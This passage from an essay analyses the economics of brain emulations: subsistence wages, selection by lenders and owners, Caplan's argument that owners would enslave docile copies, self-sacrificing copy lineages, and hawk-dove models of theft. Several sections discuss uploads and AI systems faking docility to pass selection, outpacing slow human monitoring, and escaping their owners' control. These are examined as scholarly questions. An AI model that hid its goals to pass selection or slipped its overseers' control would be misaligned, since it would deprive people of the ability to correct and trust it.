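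The value of unusual workers sets a firmer limit. Clients who want a particular novelist's books will not accept a cheaper novelist's instead, so her lineage can charge well above its threshold as long as its members do not compete with one another. But Hanson expects that in a more competitive economy, products will vary less and cost will matter more. In most jobs, being different would raise pay only as far as buyers found the difference useful.

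### Whether able people would accept such terms

Hanson acknowledged that few of the people who would make productive uploads today would work at subsistence levels. His argument needs only a few, but they must be both exceptionally able and content with very little. Whether such people exist depends on how the two traits are correlated. If one person in a thousand is able enough, one in a thousand is willing enough, and the traits are unrelated, then about 8,000 of eight billion people have both. If each trait occurs in only one person in a million, probably nobody has both.

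There is some evidence that ability and hard work go together. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson observed that the people we most respect and celebrate tend to be workaholics. He also noted that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, so ordinary people are well able to work long hours. Neither fact shows that able people would work such hours for almost nothing, because today's workaholics usually get money or status and many nineteenth-century workers had little choice.

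A contributor to *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of a chapter by Bostrom, thought people need only be willing to create copies who will earn low wages, not to give everything to an employer. If many people are willing, little selection would be needed. The copies would also be free of hunger, pain and illness, and would live in surroundings we would call luxurious. Another contributor suggested that some people would agree to almost any terms because they would not regard the copy as themselves. But such a copy would wake up as the same self-interested person, now poor and in debt, and may not work willingly. An original's consent therefore doesn't reliably predict how well its copies will work, and lineages whose members sincerely accepted the bargain should outcompete those whose members resent it.

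Caplan drew the harsher conclusion that most uploads would be copies of humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve their employers without complaint, which would make docility as important as diligence. Slate Star Codex added that employers could use tweaks that work like stimulants to stop workers' minds from wandering. Hanson replied that such workers would be less productive, because breaks raise output even in people who are already motivated, wandering minds notice hidden problems and opportunities, and workers who attend only to the task at hand often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. His argument is a good reason to doubt that the most successful uploads in jobs like law or management would be mindless. It is weaker for a spur with an hour's routine work, which has no career to build and will end before it needs a break.

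## Selection by owners and lenders

Flora's copies spread because they accept low pay, but each new copy needs hardware, and often somebody else pays for it. Whoever pays can decide which upload to copy. An upload population would therefore change partly the way cattle breeds do, as people select for the traits they want.

Hanson expected the choices of owners and lenders to speed up the change in values. In 1994 he wrote that investors would look for "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values", because those people would be the most likely to repay their loans. Unplanned selection removes unprofitable lineages only after they run out of money, whereas a lender who foresees that outcome refuses the loan, so the lineage never grows.

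Lenders and owners would select copies differently. A lender wants repayment and must leave the copy with a life it will accept. Hanson suggested that lenders might refuse any upload whose fellow copies had deliberately defaulted, or might lend to a whole lineage at once. Either practice would favor lineages whose members keep their promises. An owner keeps everything a copy produces beyond its upkeep, so the copy's consent matters only if resentment lowers its output. Dora, the lawyer who would not work for less than 60 a month, would leave a free market if wages fell below that, but she could not leave if someone owned her.

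### How far one round of choice can go

Suppose a lender tests a million volunteers for drive, the capacity to keep working without letup, and copies only the top scorer. Suppose also that drive follows a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that roughly describes people's heights. A score that one person in a million reaches lies about 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. (The standard deviation measures how widely a trait varies, and about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the mean.)

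Animal breeders cannot gain that much in one generation. If genes account for half the variation in a trait, two parents 4.75 standard deviations above the mean will have offspring that average about 2.4 above it, whereas copies of an upload at 4.75 all start at 4.75.

Now suppose that drive and kindness have a correlation of −0.3. People who are one standard deviation above the mean in drive are then, on average, 0.3 below it in kindness. The top scorer's expected kindness is

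−0.3 × 4.75 ≈ −1.4 standard deviations,

which is lower than the kindness of about 92 people in 100. The top scorer could be an exception, but the chance that he or she is kinder than average is only about 7 percent. The lender did not want unkind workers and never measured kindness.

Choosing many founders would not remove the shortfall in kindness. If a thousand lenders each picked a winner from a different million people, traits unrelated to drive would average out across the winners, but the shortfall would remain because it is expected in every winner. A less selective search would help only a little, since choosing one person in a thousand still lowers expected kindness by 0.9 standard deviations.

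The correlation of −0.3 is only an illustration. At −0.1, kindness would fall by about half a standard deviation, and at +0.3 it would rise by 1.4 standard deviations. There is little evidence on real traits. In Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson places docility within the five-factor model, psychologists' standard description of personality, as part of a group of traits called passivity. Passivity goes mainly with neuroticism, or proneness to distress, but passive people also tend to be more agreeable and less open to new experience. An owner who bred for docility might therefore get uploads that were anxious and incurious but kinder than average. Hanson gave no figures for these correlations, and patterns among ordinary people may not hold among people who are one in a million.

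A lender who cared about kindness could protect it while giving up little drive. Even with the correlation of −0.3, the most driven person with above-average kindness in a population of a million would be about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean in drive, compared with 4.75 for the most driven person overall. But a lender who gains nothing from kindness has no financial reason to accept even that small loss.

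### Caplan's case for docile slaves

In 2016, Hanson and his colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, argued on their blogs about whom employers would choose to copy. They agreed that the criterion would be productivity. Hanson wrote in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that employers in a competitive upload economy look for the most productive combination of founders, tweaks, training and working methods. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2016) that the whole forecast depends on who gets copied, and that no standard academic theory answers that question. He predicted that the copies would be humble workaholics and that their creators would treat them as slaves.

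Caplan argued that most people would not see uploads as human, so the law would not either. On Econlib he predicted that people would treat uploads worse than they treat animals, and more like characters in a video game. The makers of the first uploads would decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. If neither morality nor law stopped them, they could enslave the copies, and their only selfish reason not to would be that they didn't know what each worker could do.

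Threats work poorly when an owner doesn't know how much workers can produce. A quota set too low lets them work less than they could, and one set too high forces the owner to punish people who did their best. On Econlib, Caplan gave the example of an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output and must then kill 90 percent of the slaves. He thought this problem explained why slave owners often added rewards, such as cash or better treatment.

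Copying would remove much of that ignorance. An owner could run a few dozen copies of one upload, give them life-or-death incentives, and see what they achieved. The owner could then demand the same of every later copy and threaten terrible pain if it fell short. Docile founders would be the most profitable because owners would spend less on frightening them. Caplan also thought that uploads bred for docility would be unlikely to organize a rebellion.

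He applied this forecast to a large majority of uploads, not all. He doubted that uploads would be conscious, so he considered the outcome very good, with humans becoming rich and nobody suffering. Someone who thinks uploads would be conscious could accept his forecast and be horrified by it.

### The evidence from slavery

Hanson responded with a quick survey of research on the economics of slavery. He reported that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and that about 0.3 percent of people are slaves today, mostly through debt. But the rarity of slavery among humans is weak evidence about uploads because, as Hanson himself pointed out, if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive captive could fill every job in which slavery was the most efficient arrangement. How common slavery became would then depend largely on the number of such jobs.

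Hanson separated control over a worker's pain, actions and income. Slave owners who took full control typically did so for simple work, such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. Slaves in complex jobs, where motivation mattered more, often kept some of their earnings and some control over how they worked. Hanson expected most uploads to have complex jobs. He thought investors could do about as well by lending to uploads as by owning them, without the damage that slavery does to motivation.

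Caplan objected that research on motivating workers mostly covers people who can quit. He cited the scientists who built Stalin's nuclear bomb quickly while fearing execution. Hanson countered that the few hundred most productive people in the world are not driven by threats of pain. Neither example settles whether threats make people who cannot quit more productive, because the world's most productive people can quit, and one successful project cannot show whether its scientists would have worked more slowly without the fear.

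A commenter on Econlib argued that slaves should be at least as productive as employees, because an owner can offer every reward that an employer can and also make threats. But an owner can also take the rewards back, so a promise of pay or eventual freedom is worth less to someone who cannot enforce it in court.

In *My Caplan Turing Test* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that owners would prioritize docility only if rebellions were frequent and costly. In that case, slavery would lose to free labor, because owners would either lose money to rebellions or have docile workers who lacked initiative. This is persuasive if docility greatly reduces productivity. If it reduces productivity only slightly, owners could screen for it about as cheaply as the lender in the earlier example could have screened for kindness.

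Hanson also noted that the first scans would destroy the brain. People would volunteer only if they expected decent treatment, so anyone who planned to enslave the first uploads would have to kill the founders against their will. This argument applies more strongly to the earliest uploads than to later ones. A saved state could outlast the laws in force when its founder volunteered, and Hanson admitted that he could offer little assurance that attitudes toward slavery would stay the same.

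Hanson's survey contained errors that made slavery look more marginal than it was. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, disputed the claim that slaves made up about 10 percent of the population in the American South. The share was at least 25 percent in Tennessee and as high as 57 percent in South Carolina. The survey also equated indentured servitude with slavery, which Hansen said historians do not do. The South had well-developed credit markets that helped people buy slaves, contrary to Hanson's suggestion that failures in credit markets might explain why Southern slavery did not turn into debt. Better credit therefore might not replace slavery with debt among uploads, since lenders could finance owners too.

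Slavery can also spread when it is inefficient. Hornbeck and Logan (2023), in *One Giant Leap*, estimated that emancipation raised US productivity by 35 percent, counting the enormous harm that slavery did to enslaved people. Owners did not bear that harm, and according to Econlib, decades of research have established that slavery was profitable for the average owner. If owners choose which uploads to copy, selection will favor uploads that are profitable to own, even when the uploads lose more than the owners gain.

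### When owning a worker pays

Slavery might still pay badly in an upload economy because wages would be so low. An owner's profit is the value of a slave's output minus the cost of upkeep and supervision. A free Flora earns 12 a month and costs 10 to run, so enslaving her would yield at most 2 a month, before the cost of supervision. A commenter on Overcoming Bias calculated that if uploads earned 0.1 percent more than subsistence, spending 0.1 percent of an upload's running cost on monitoring would consume the entire profit. In an unsigned reply to a review of *The Age of Em*, the writer, apparently Hanson, guessed that pay would typically be 10 percent above subsistence, which would leave more profit for an owner.

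This argument works only if the most able uploads are also willing to work for almost nothing. Suppose Dora can draft two contracts in the time Flora takes to draft one. Dora's work is then worth 24 a month at the prevailing price, far below the 60 she demands when free. If someone owned her, they would earn 24 from her work and pay 10 to run her. Even if captivity halved her output, the owner would still earn 12, enough to cover her hardware.

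Slavery would therefore be most profitable where able people refuse the going wage. If slavery did not reduce Dora's output much, competing owners could run more copies of her until contracts became too cheap for Flora to earn a living. Willingness to work for little, Flora's advantage in a free market, would then no longer determine whose copies spread. Ability would still matter, and so would being easy to control.

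### Slow owners and fast uploads

Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, questioned whether owners could use the information that copying provides. In a comment on Caplan's post, he argued that test results are a good guide only if tasks stay much the same over long periods of the uploads' subjective time. If a human owner checked on ordinary uploads once a day, they might experience three or four years between checks. McCluskey compared this to the longest sea voyages of a few centuries ago, when owners on land could not supervise the crew. The fastest managers might work for thousands of subjective years between checks. He expected a company under close human control to be too slow to compete with one that gave its managers more freedom.

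Owners could avoid some of this by running uploads more slowly. Because cost rises roughly in proportion to speed, a thousand copies at human speed cost about as much as one copy at a thousand times that speed. If the work divides easily, owners could get the same output from the slower copies and still monitor them. But a long chain of decisions, such as designing a product and correcting its faults, would take a thousand times longer.

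Owners could also appoint fast uploads as overseers. McCluskey thought that upload managers would feel empathy for the uploads under them, as human managers do for their employees. Caplan observed that slave owners chose overseers for their lack of sympathy, and upload owners could do the same. They would need only one capable and callous person, whose copies could oversee workers everywhere. Slavery might then multiply both docile workers and the harsh overseers who controlled them. The overseers would be fewer, but they would hold most of the day-to-day power.

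### Breeding as domestication

Selection by owners need not produce overseers like these. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would make AI systems selfish and eager for power, because they would vary, pass on their features and succeed at different rates. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accepted that these conditions are enough for natural selection in a minimal sense. But they pointed out that dog breeding meets the same conditions, and many breeds have become meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding.

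A population is usually considered domesticated if humans control its reproduction. When humans decide which animals breed, their aims determine which traits spread. Boudry and Friederich thought that AI had so far been domesticated in this sense, since developers decide which systems to build and release. They added that domesticated systems can still be dangerous, because some breeders want fighting dogs and an army might want lethal machines.

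Their argument applies to uploads with some changes. AI developers borrow ideas from one another's systems, which mixes their lineages and weakens natural selection. Exact copying keeps upload lineages separate, so selection between them would have more effect. But an owner who only copies uploads can choose only among the available founders, whereas a dog breeder can develop a breed unlike any earlier dog over many generations.

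Breeders also get traits they did not choose. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that became poisonous when breeders unknowingly reactivated a dormant gene. Owners who copied uploads without understanding their minds would be in a similar position. Boudry and Friederich also cite Darwin's idea of "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed simply by keeping the animals they like best. The lender who looked only for drive and got unkind workers was selecting unconsciously.

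Competition between breeders could make matters worse, but Boudry and Friederich gave examples in which it did not. Airlines competed for passengers who wanted safe flights, and flying became much safer. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich credited regulation and liability as well as customers' preferences. Among uploads, these pressures would work best against faults that customers notice. A client would soon object to an uploaded lawyer who stole from the firm's accounts, but might never learn how that lawyer treated other uploads.

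The candidates may also know what the breeder wants. Boudry and Friederich considered an AI that hides its selfishness in order to pass selection, and replied that the argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. That reply does not work for uploads, because their founders are people who already care about their own survival and can work out that docile candidates get copied. Some would pretend to be docile, and if owners cannot tell the difference, selection for docility will also favor candidates who are good at pretending.

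### When uploads would leave their breeders' control

By Boudry and Friederich's test, an upload remains domesticated as long as someone else decides whether to copy it. Its own wish for copies then has little effect. Ada, who loves having copies of herself, gets none if her owner has no use for them, while an upload that dislikes being copied may have millions. Under these conditions, a replication-maximizing mind would gain an advantage only by being useful to the people who decide.

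Owners and lenders would have less say over which uploads are copied once uploads could pay for their own copies. An upload that repaid its loan and saved its wages could buy hardware without asking a lender. Hanson expects humans' share of income to fall slowly during the upload era, so a growing share of lenders would be uploads. Caplan expects uploads to own nothing, which would keep the decision with humans. McCluskey asked what would stop uploads from starting their own companies and becoming rich before humans could react. An owner could also lose control much more suddenly, through theft of a saved state or a successful revolt.

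Control might also pass to uploads without any transfer of ownership. A fast company would have to decide many times a day how many copies of each worker to run. Its human owners could not review every decision, so they would leave the choice to upload managers, who might favor their own lineages. House cats are a partial precedent, since people own them but most cats choose their own mates.

Animals that escape their breeders go feral, and blind selection takes over again. Boudry and Friederich doubted that this would happen to highly intelligent AI, which could plan its own development. Independent uploads could plan too, and each lineage might choose its future members carefully. But unless the lineages agreed on a common plan, nobody would be choosing among lineages. Those that chose to grow would outnumber those that chose to stay small, even if every lineage's plan succeeded.

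Breeding for docility would reduce the number of lineages inclined to break away, but a few exceptions could still grow into a majority. In the earlier monthly example, a type that started at one in a million became a majority within four years. An independent lineage would need more hardware to grow that fast, and hardware owners who noticed it early could refuse to sell to it.

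## Copies that sacrifice themselves for their lineage

A lineage that owned its hardware could test and select its own members, as a breeder would, and could do this most thoroughly if its copies accepted deletion. Shulman called a group of related uploads whose members accept deletion a superorganism, a word biologists use for ant and bee colonies. He argued that superorganisms would be so productive that, in an unregulated market, they would become most of the upload population.

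### How accepting deletion raises output

Shulman began with the kind of restart the hospital used for its surgeon, in which a fresh copy of a member at its best does each short task. For a longer job, a copy first learns what the job requires, then the lineage saves it and starts more copies from that state. Shulman thought this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

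Experimenting on copies could raise output further. A lineage could teach thousands or millions of copies of one member by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next round, and delete the rest. It could also alter the emulation software to mimic drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expected most alterations to leave copies impaired or mentally ill, so a lineage could sustain the search only if failed copies gave up their hardware. Restarting copies at their best raises output once, but improvements from experiments accumulate. If each round added 1 percent, 70 rounds would double a member's output. A lineage could eventually surpass anything its founder could do, which selecting among founders cannot achieve. Some methods might work only on the mind they were developed on, so rivals could not borrow them.

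Copies made from one saved state begin with the same motives, so a lineage could test a state for loyalty by putting some of its copies through staged temptations and inspecting their software. It could then staff itself with copies of a state that passed. If each copy stopped running before experience changed its values, any number of them could act together without contracts or police.

Flora's copies could have earned more by limiting their numbers, but any of them could have gained by undercutting the others. Loyal members of a superorganism would not undercut each other, because none of them wants the money for itself. Shulman thought a lineage could pay for its experiments by limiting its numbers, whereas an improved upload that copied itself freely would soon drive its own wages down to subsistence. But the lineage's restraint would not stop outsiders, so it would still have to keep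 thieves away from its saved states.

Even a modest advantage in productivity could determine which lineage gets the hardware. Suppose Greta's copies accept deletion and do 10 percent more work per machine than Flora's, and a machine costs 10 a month. If competition among lineages like Greta's pushes prices down to the cost of hardware, a month of Flora's work will sell for 10 ÷ 1.1, or about 9.09. Flora cannot pay for her machine, even if she gives up the 2 a month she used to keep for herself.

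### Hamilton's rule for exact copies

Biologists explain self-sacrifice with a rule that W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. A gene for helping relatives spreads if

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the helper's loss in offspring, *b* is the recipient's gain, and *r* is their relatedness, the chance that the recipient has inherited the same gene. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so dying for siblings pays only if it saves more than two of them. As Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, explain, relatedness is 1 in a group of clones, so help pays whenever the benefit exceeds the cost.

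Exact copies also have a relatedness of 1. Suppose a tired copy gives up its machine to a fresh one that will do 10 percent more work, and that work pays for further copies. The lineage gains more work than it loses, so selection favors the sacrifice. If the two were only as closely related as siblings, the fresh copy would have to do more than twice as much work as the tired one.

The rule never favors sacrifice for outsiders whose relatedness is zero, however much they would benefit. Relatedness can also be negative, because biologists measure it against the population average, and the rule can then favor spite, which means harming oneself to harm others. If a lineage makes up a share *p* of the population, its relatedness to everyone else is −*p*/(1 − *p*). A lineage with 1 percent of the population raises its share by sacrificing a copy only if this destroys more than 99 outsiders. For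 a lineage with half the population, destroying more than one is enough. The calculation leaves out trade and retaliation, but it suggests that hostility would be more advantageous in a world of a few large lineages than in one of many small ones.

### When copies stop being alike

Common descent is a poor guide to relatedness once copies have diverged. Howe and colleagues point out that only relatedness at the gene that controls a trait matters. A new mutation is absent from every other member of the group, so relatedness at that gene is zero even if all the other genes are identical.

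Uploads can diverge through experience alone. Suppose one of Greta's copies decides, after some years of work, that her own life matters more than the lineage. She still has Greta's childhood memories, but sacrificing for her no longer helps spread the disposition to sacrifice. For uploads, *r* should therefore measure how much more likely a recipient is than a random upload to share the helper's disposition. If a tenth of the lineage has changed like this, and almost nobody outside it has the disposition, *r* falls to about 0.9. The benefit of a sacrifice must then exceed the loss by at least 11 percent, so Greta's 10 percent gain is no longer enough.

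Shared values can also unite uploads with different founders. Shulman defined superorganisms by their members' willingness to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, whatever the reason. But the members must want the same outcome, as a commenter on *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson's reply to Shulman, pointed out. A thousand copies of Clara, the thieving lawyer, would have identical values, but each would want money for herself and would empty the others' accounts.

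Shulman explained how an upload that cares only about its own future could still found a superorganism. Suppose A is about to split into B and C, and cares equally about both because each will continue its life. By default, B and C will each care only about themselves. A's wishes are more likely to come true if each copy cares about the other as much as itself, so A has a selfish reason to train that concern into them.

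### What clones do in nature

Animal bodies show how far cooperation among clones can go, since most of their cells give up any chance of founding a new body. Howe and colleagues report that multicellular life arose at least 25 times, but that complex bodies with several kinds of sterile cell evolved only where groups grew by cell division. Some slime molds form a body by gathering separate cells. In one species these cells have an average relatedness of 0.98, yet selfish cells can still spread by becoming spores more often than their share while others form the sterile stalk. Ants and bees evolved worker castes with a relatedness of only one half, but their ancestors' queens mated with one male for life, so a worker was as closely related to her siblings as she would have been to her own offspring.

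Starting from a single clone does not guarantee lasting cooperation. In *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) grew 16 lines of a fungus through 31 rounds of reproduction. Eight lines came from a strain whose colonies fuse when they meet, and eight from a mutant that cannot fuse. Spore yield fell to about a third of its starting level, on average, in the lines that could fuse, but did not change significantly in the mutant lines. All eight lines that could fuse contained cheaters, which invested less in the shared colony but produced a larger share of its spores. Two of these cheaters, grown alone, produced about 1/7 and 1/64 as many spores as their ancestor.

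Every colony in both groups began as a single spore, but the groups differed in whether a cheater could live off its neighbors. A lineage of uploads would resemble the fusing fungus if its members shared one budget and any member who did well could be copied. If each team instead started from one saved state and had to support itself, a selfish state would produce a team of only selfish members, which would tend to fail.

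Cheating can also appear suddenly among near-identical relatives. *A caste differentiation mutant elucidates the evolution of ant social parasites* (Trible, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant found in a laboratory colony of clonal ants, where it had arisen a few generations earlier, probably through a single mutational event. These ants look like miniature queens, lay about twice as many eggs as the others, and forage less. They do well only while they are rare. All of them survived to adulthood when they made up a tenth of the pupae or less, but only about half did when they were the majority.

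*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes cancer as a similar breakdown of cooperation. Cancer cells multiply unchecked, survive when they should die, stop doing their specialized jobs, take more than their share of resources, and damage their surroundings. An upload could do the same by copying itself without permission, resisting deletion, neglecting its job and hoarding hardware.

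Most cancers die with their host, so selection has little time to refine them. A few spread from one animal to another. *De novo evolution of transmissible tumours in hydra* lists 14 such cancers known in the wild, two of them in Tasmanian devils. One of the two began in a single female devil. It kills nearly every animal that catches it, according to Storfer, Beer and colleagues (2025) in *The devil in more detail*. *Tyrosine kinase targeting uncovers oncogenic pathway plasticity in Tasmanian devil transmissible cancers* reports that this cancer has spread across more than 90 percent of Tasmania, partly because its cells carry fewer of the molecules that help immune systems recognize them.

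Transmissible cancers are the closer parallel for uploads. Most body cells can't survive outside the body, but any upload could start a new lineage if it reached a computer. A rogue copy would also know its siblings' habits and what persuades them. *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* similarly notes that the social parasites of insects are often close relatives of their hosts and can therefore evade the colony's defenses.

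### How groups of clones keep cheating down

Bodies and insect colonies limit cheating in several ways that a lineage could adopt. Most animals can begin life as a single cell, so a cheating mutation ends up in every cell of some offspring and in no cells of the others. Restarting a whole team from one saved state would have the same effect. Many animals also set aside their reproductive cells early, after only four cell divisions in one well-studied worm, so later mutations elsewhere in the body die with the body. A lineage could likewise make new copies only from a guarded archive, never from working members.

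Policing deals with cheaters that still appear. Honeybee workers remove eggs laid by other workers, and animal cells have built-in checks that halt or kill them if they start multiplying improperly. These defenses can work in very large groups. Aktipis and colleagues note that whales and elephants get less cancer than would be expected from their number of cells. But cancer still occurs in almost all vertebrates, so a lineage with billions of members would probably have some cheaters.

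### Why a copy might accept its own end

Unlike the cells in a body, an upload would need a reason to die. Shulman thought several views already common among people would provide one. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, through memories, intentions and character, rather than being the same individual. On that view, if a copy ends and another starts from last night's saved state, little is lost except a day's memories.

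Other people might regard deletion as death and accept it anyway. Shulman suggested that a soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Someone who judges acts only by their results might agree to be replaced by an upload that would do more good.

Shulman cited a 2009 survey of philosophers in which more than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a larger survey from 2020, in which 35 percent answered survival and 40 percent death. Fewer thought a person would survive having their brain replaced with a digital emulation, with 27.5 percent answering survival and 54 percent death.

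People who think uploading kills them would probably be less willing to volunteer for a scan that destroys the brain, so founders would tend to hold more relaxed views than these philosophers. But the survey questions concern a person with one successor and, as Shulman acknowledged, do not cover copies that exist side by side. An upload could believe it had survived the scan and still see its own deletion as death, because no other copy would remember its last hours.

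Hanson expected selection to favor people untroubled by the end of a short-lived copy. He repeated in *Ems Like Alters?* that this "cavalier" attitude would come to dominate if it made lineages more productive. He and Shulman disagree about whether selection would also favor devotion to the lineage.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson argued that ordinary contracts and property could achieve most of the gains Shulman described. Before it started, a copy could agree to receive certain resources and to have its life end when it could no longer support itself. He noted that farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not yield enough food. Selection would favor uploads who accepted such terms peacefully, but they would not have to love their lineage. Every lineage would also need property rights to protect it from theft and enslavement by others, so applying the same rules among its own members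 would be little extra burden.

This reply is strong where courts work and someone other than the copy controls the hardware. Without those conditions it is weaker, because a copy in its last hour has nothing to lose by breaking its contract. Shulman expected shared values to help most where the law could not, such as in preventing piracy or organizing political action.

Hanson also thought that maintaining shared values would take a lot of resources. He suspected that Shulman pictured values as a small file that could be the same in every copy. If values are mixed up with skills and beliefs, copies that adapt to different jobs may come to want different things, and finding and removing those differences could take a lot of work. He added that human minds already fit well into loyal teams, so pushing them further toward loyalty might weaken something else, such as mental agility.

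Frequent restarts would prevent the drift, but they would also erase what copies learn. Suppose a copy that restarts every morning does 10 percent more work than one that carries on, but the continuing copy improves by 0.1 percent each working day. The continuing copy pulls ahead after 96 working days. The lineage could save her as its new starting point, but that would also save any change in her values. A lineage active in a thousand trades would have a thousand such copies to check. Hanson saw no easy way to merge what the copies had learned into one mind, and a single generalist copy might be worse at each job than a specialist.

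Hanson's last objection was about the size of upload organizations. Values are usually more alike within one brain than within a family or species, and within a firm than within a nation. Even people with identical values can coordinate badly. He concluded that Shulman had shown at most that upload organizations might be somewhat larger than today's, and saw no reason to expect them to span the world. In a note added later, he accepted that all the workers in a range of tasks might be copies of one highly trained upload and would therefore coordinate a bit better.

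A whale's body holds together an enormous number of specialized cells, but those cells specialize by using different parts of the instructions they all inherit. An upload that learns a trade acquires something its siblings lack, and its values may change in the process, so whales are not a clear counterexample to Hanson. Superorganisms therefore seem most likely among copies that do similar, short tasks, where restarts lose little and one saved state can serve every copy. Shulman's case is much weaker for a lineage that spans many trades, and weaker still for one that tries to run the world.

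### Generosity that stops at the lineage

Even a small superorganism can treat insiders and outsiders very differently. Lineages like Clara's, whose members rob one another, would lose to lineages whose members cooperate, but that competition would not remove a willingness to rob outsiders. Shulman imagined a war in which a power made up of superorganisms would accept losing 90 percent of its members because it could soon replace them.

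Some Cape honeybees belong to a lineage that spreads at outsiders' expense. According to *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*, the nearly identical descendants of a single worker have been invading the colonies of a neighboring subspecies in South Africa since 1990. The invaders lay eggs, and the host colony loses its queen and eventually dies. Thousands of colonies die this way each year.

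Uploads could do great harm without such parasitism. Greta's copies might die for one another every day and feel no ill will toward Flora, yet still outbid her for the machine she needs to stay alive. They would have a selfish reason to spare her only if she had something to trade, could retaliate, or was protected by a law they could not safely break.

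## Whether seizing resources pays better than working

Greta's copies took Flora's machine by paying more for it. They could also have taken it by force, in which case it would not have mattered who did more work. Whether competition favors uploads who rob or uploads who work depends largely on how much an attacker loses by attacking.

### Fighting over a machine

Biologists study such contests with the hawk-dove game, which the teaching page *Hawks & Doves* sets out. Two equally strong players want a prize worth *V*. A hawk fights for it, and a dove gives way to anyone who fights. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize, and two doves get half each on average. Two hawks fight, the loser suffers an injury that costs *C*, and each therefore averages (*V* − *C*)/2. If a share *p* of the population are hawks, the average payoffs are

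hawk: *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*

dove: (1 − *p*)*V*/2.

Hawks spread as long as they earn more than doves. If *C* is larger than *V*, the payoffs become equal when the hawks' share of the population, *p*, reaches *V*/*C*. With a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, hawks level off at 40 percent. Everyone then averages 1.2 per encounter, compared with 2 if all were doves. Doves never fight back, so only fights between hawks limit the number of hawks.

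Backups would make losing a fight less harmful, because an upload could restart from a recent snapshot and lose only a few minutes of memories and perhaps a machine. If backups cut *C* from 10 to 3, hawks earn more than doves whatever their share of the population, so they take over completely. The average payoff falls to 0.5, leaving everyone worse off, because the increase in fights outweighs the reduced harm from each one.

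Now suppose every attack brings a penalty *f*, such as a fine. Subtracting *f* from the hawk's payoff lowers the hawks' share to (*V* − 2*f*)/*C*, capped at 100 percent.

| Penalty per attack | Hawks if an injury costs 10 | Hawks if an injury costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 100% |
| 1 | 20% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 33% |
| 2 | none | none |

A penalty of half the prize eliminates hawks in both columns, so making injuries less harmful does not raise the penalty needed to stop attacks altogether. But the attacker must lose something that a backup cannot restore, such as money or future customers. The penalty is an average over all attacks, so if victims identify only one attacker in ten, each punishment must be 20, five times the prize, which an upload that owns nothing cannot pay.

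Hawks are easier to deter when owners defend their property. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* describes the "bourgeois" strategy, which is to fight for what you own and retreat from what others own. If everyone follows it, nobody fights and the average payoff is 2. A hawk in this population would average only 0.5 if an injury subtracts 10 from its payoff, but 2.25 if an injury subtracts 3, so minor injuries undermine respect for property too. A penalty of just over 0.5 on intruders would restore it, which is about a quarter of the penalty needed to stop hawks when nobody else fights back.

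The game leaves out the income a robber gives up by not working. When contract lawyers earned 100 a month, a lawyer who turned to crime gave up 90 after hardware costs. Flora, who earns 12, would give up only 2. Wages near subsistence therefore remove much of the reason to stay honest, but they also leave workers with little for anyone to steal. The best targets would be the owners of hardware or the minds of skilled workers.

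### A reputation shared by thousands of copies

In 1994 Hanson suggested that the law could hold every copy of a mind responsible for what any one of them did. Lineages could then insure against their members' fines. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects lineages to be the usual units of legal liability.

Clients would have reason to treat a lineage this way even if the law did not. If an uploaded lawyer steals, the clients of her copies learn that a mind almost identical to their own lawyer's will steal under certain conditions. Clients of a human lawyer learn very little about her from a theft by her sister.

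A shared reputation can make an otherwise profitable crime ruinous. Suppose a copy of Clara, the thieving lawyer, can steal 100 with a one in ten chance of exposure, and clients would shun an exposed thief for ten years. If she earns 2 a month beyond her upkeep, exposure would cost her 240. The theft would then cost her 24 on average, so it pays. If clients would shun all 1,000 copies in her lineage, the theft would cost the lineage 24,000 on average.

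That cost falls mainly on the other 999, and the thief may not care about them. But they have a strong reason to stop her, and they know what tempts her. Hanson also expects uploads to agree to occasional tests in simulations that they can't tell from real life. A copy who found an unguarded account would then have to consider that her own lineage might be testing her.

Editing minds weakens this kind of punishment, because a lineage could claim that an edit had changed the thief's character, and clients might be unable to check. Anonymous copies weaken it more, since nobody knows whom to shun. Hanson expects uploads to want reliable records of who was copied from whom, and to be able to verify the identity of most people they deal with. Honest lineages could refuse to trade with strangers who lacked such records. Judging people face to face would help less than it does now, since uploads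 might, as Hanson warned in 1994, consciously control the expressions that give human liars away.

A larger lineage has more to lose from a scandal, but if it supplies most of the contract lawyers, clients may have no one else to hire. Because copies share blame, anyone who stole a single copy could disgrace its whole lineage by forcing that copy to commit crimes.

### Extortion and generosity in repeated dealings

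Partners who deal with each other repeatedly can punish bad treatment themselves. The standard model is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that in each round, each player can do the other a favor that takes 1 point from the giver and adds 3 to the receiver. If both do the favor, each gains 2 points, and if neither does, both get nothing. If only one does, that player loses 1 point and the other gains 3.

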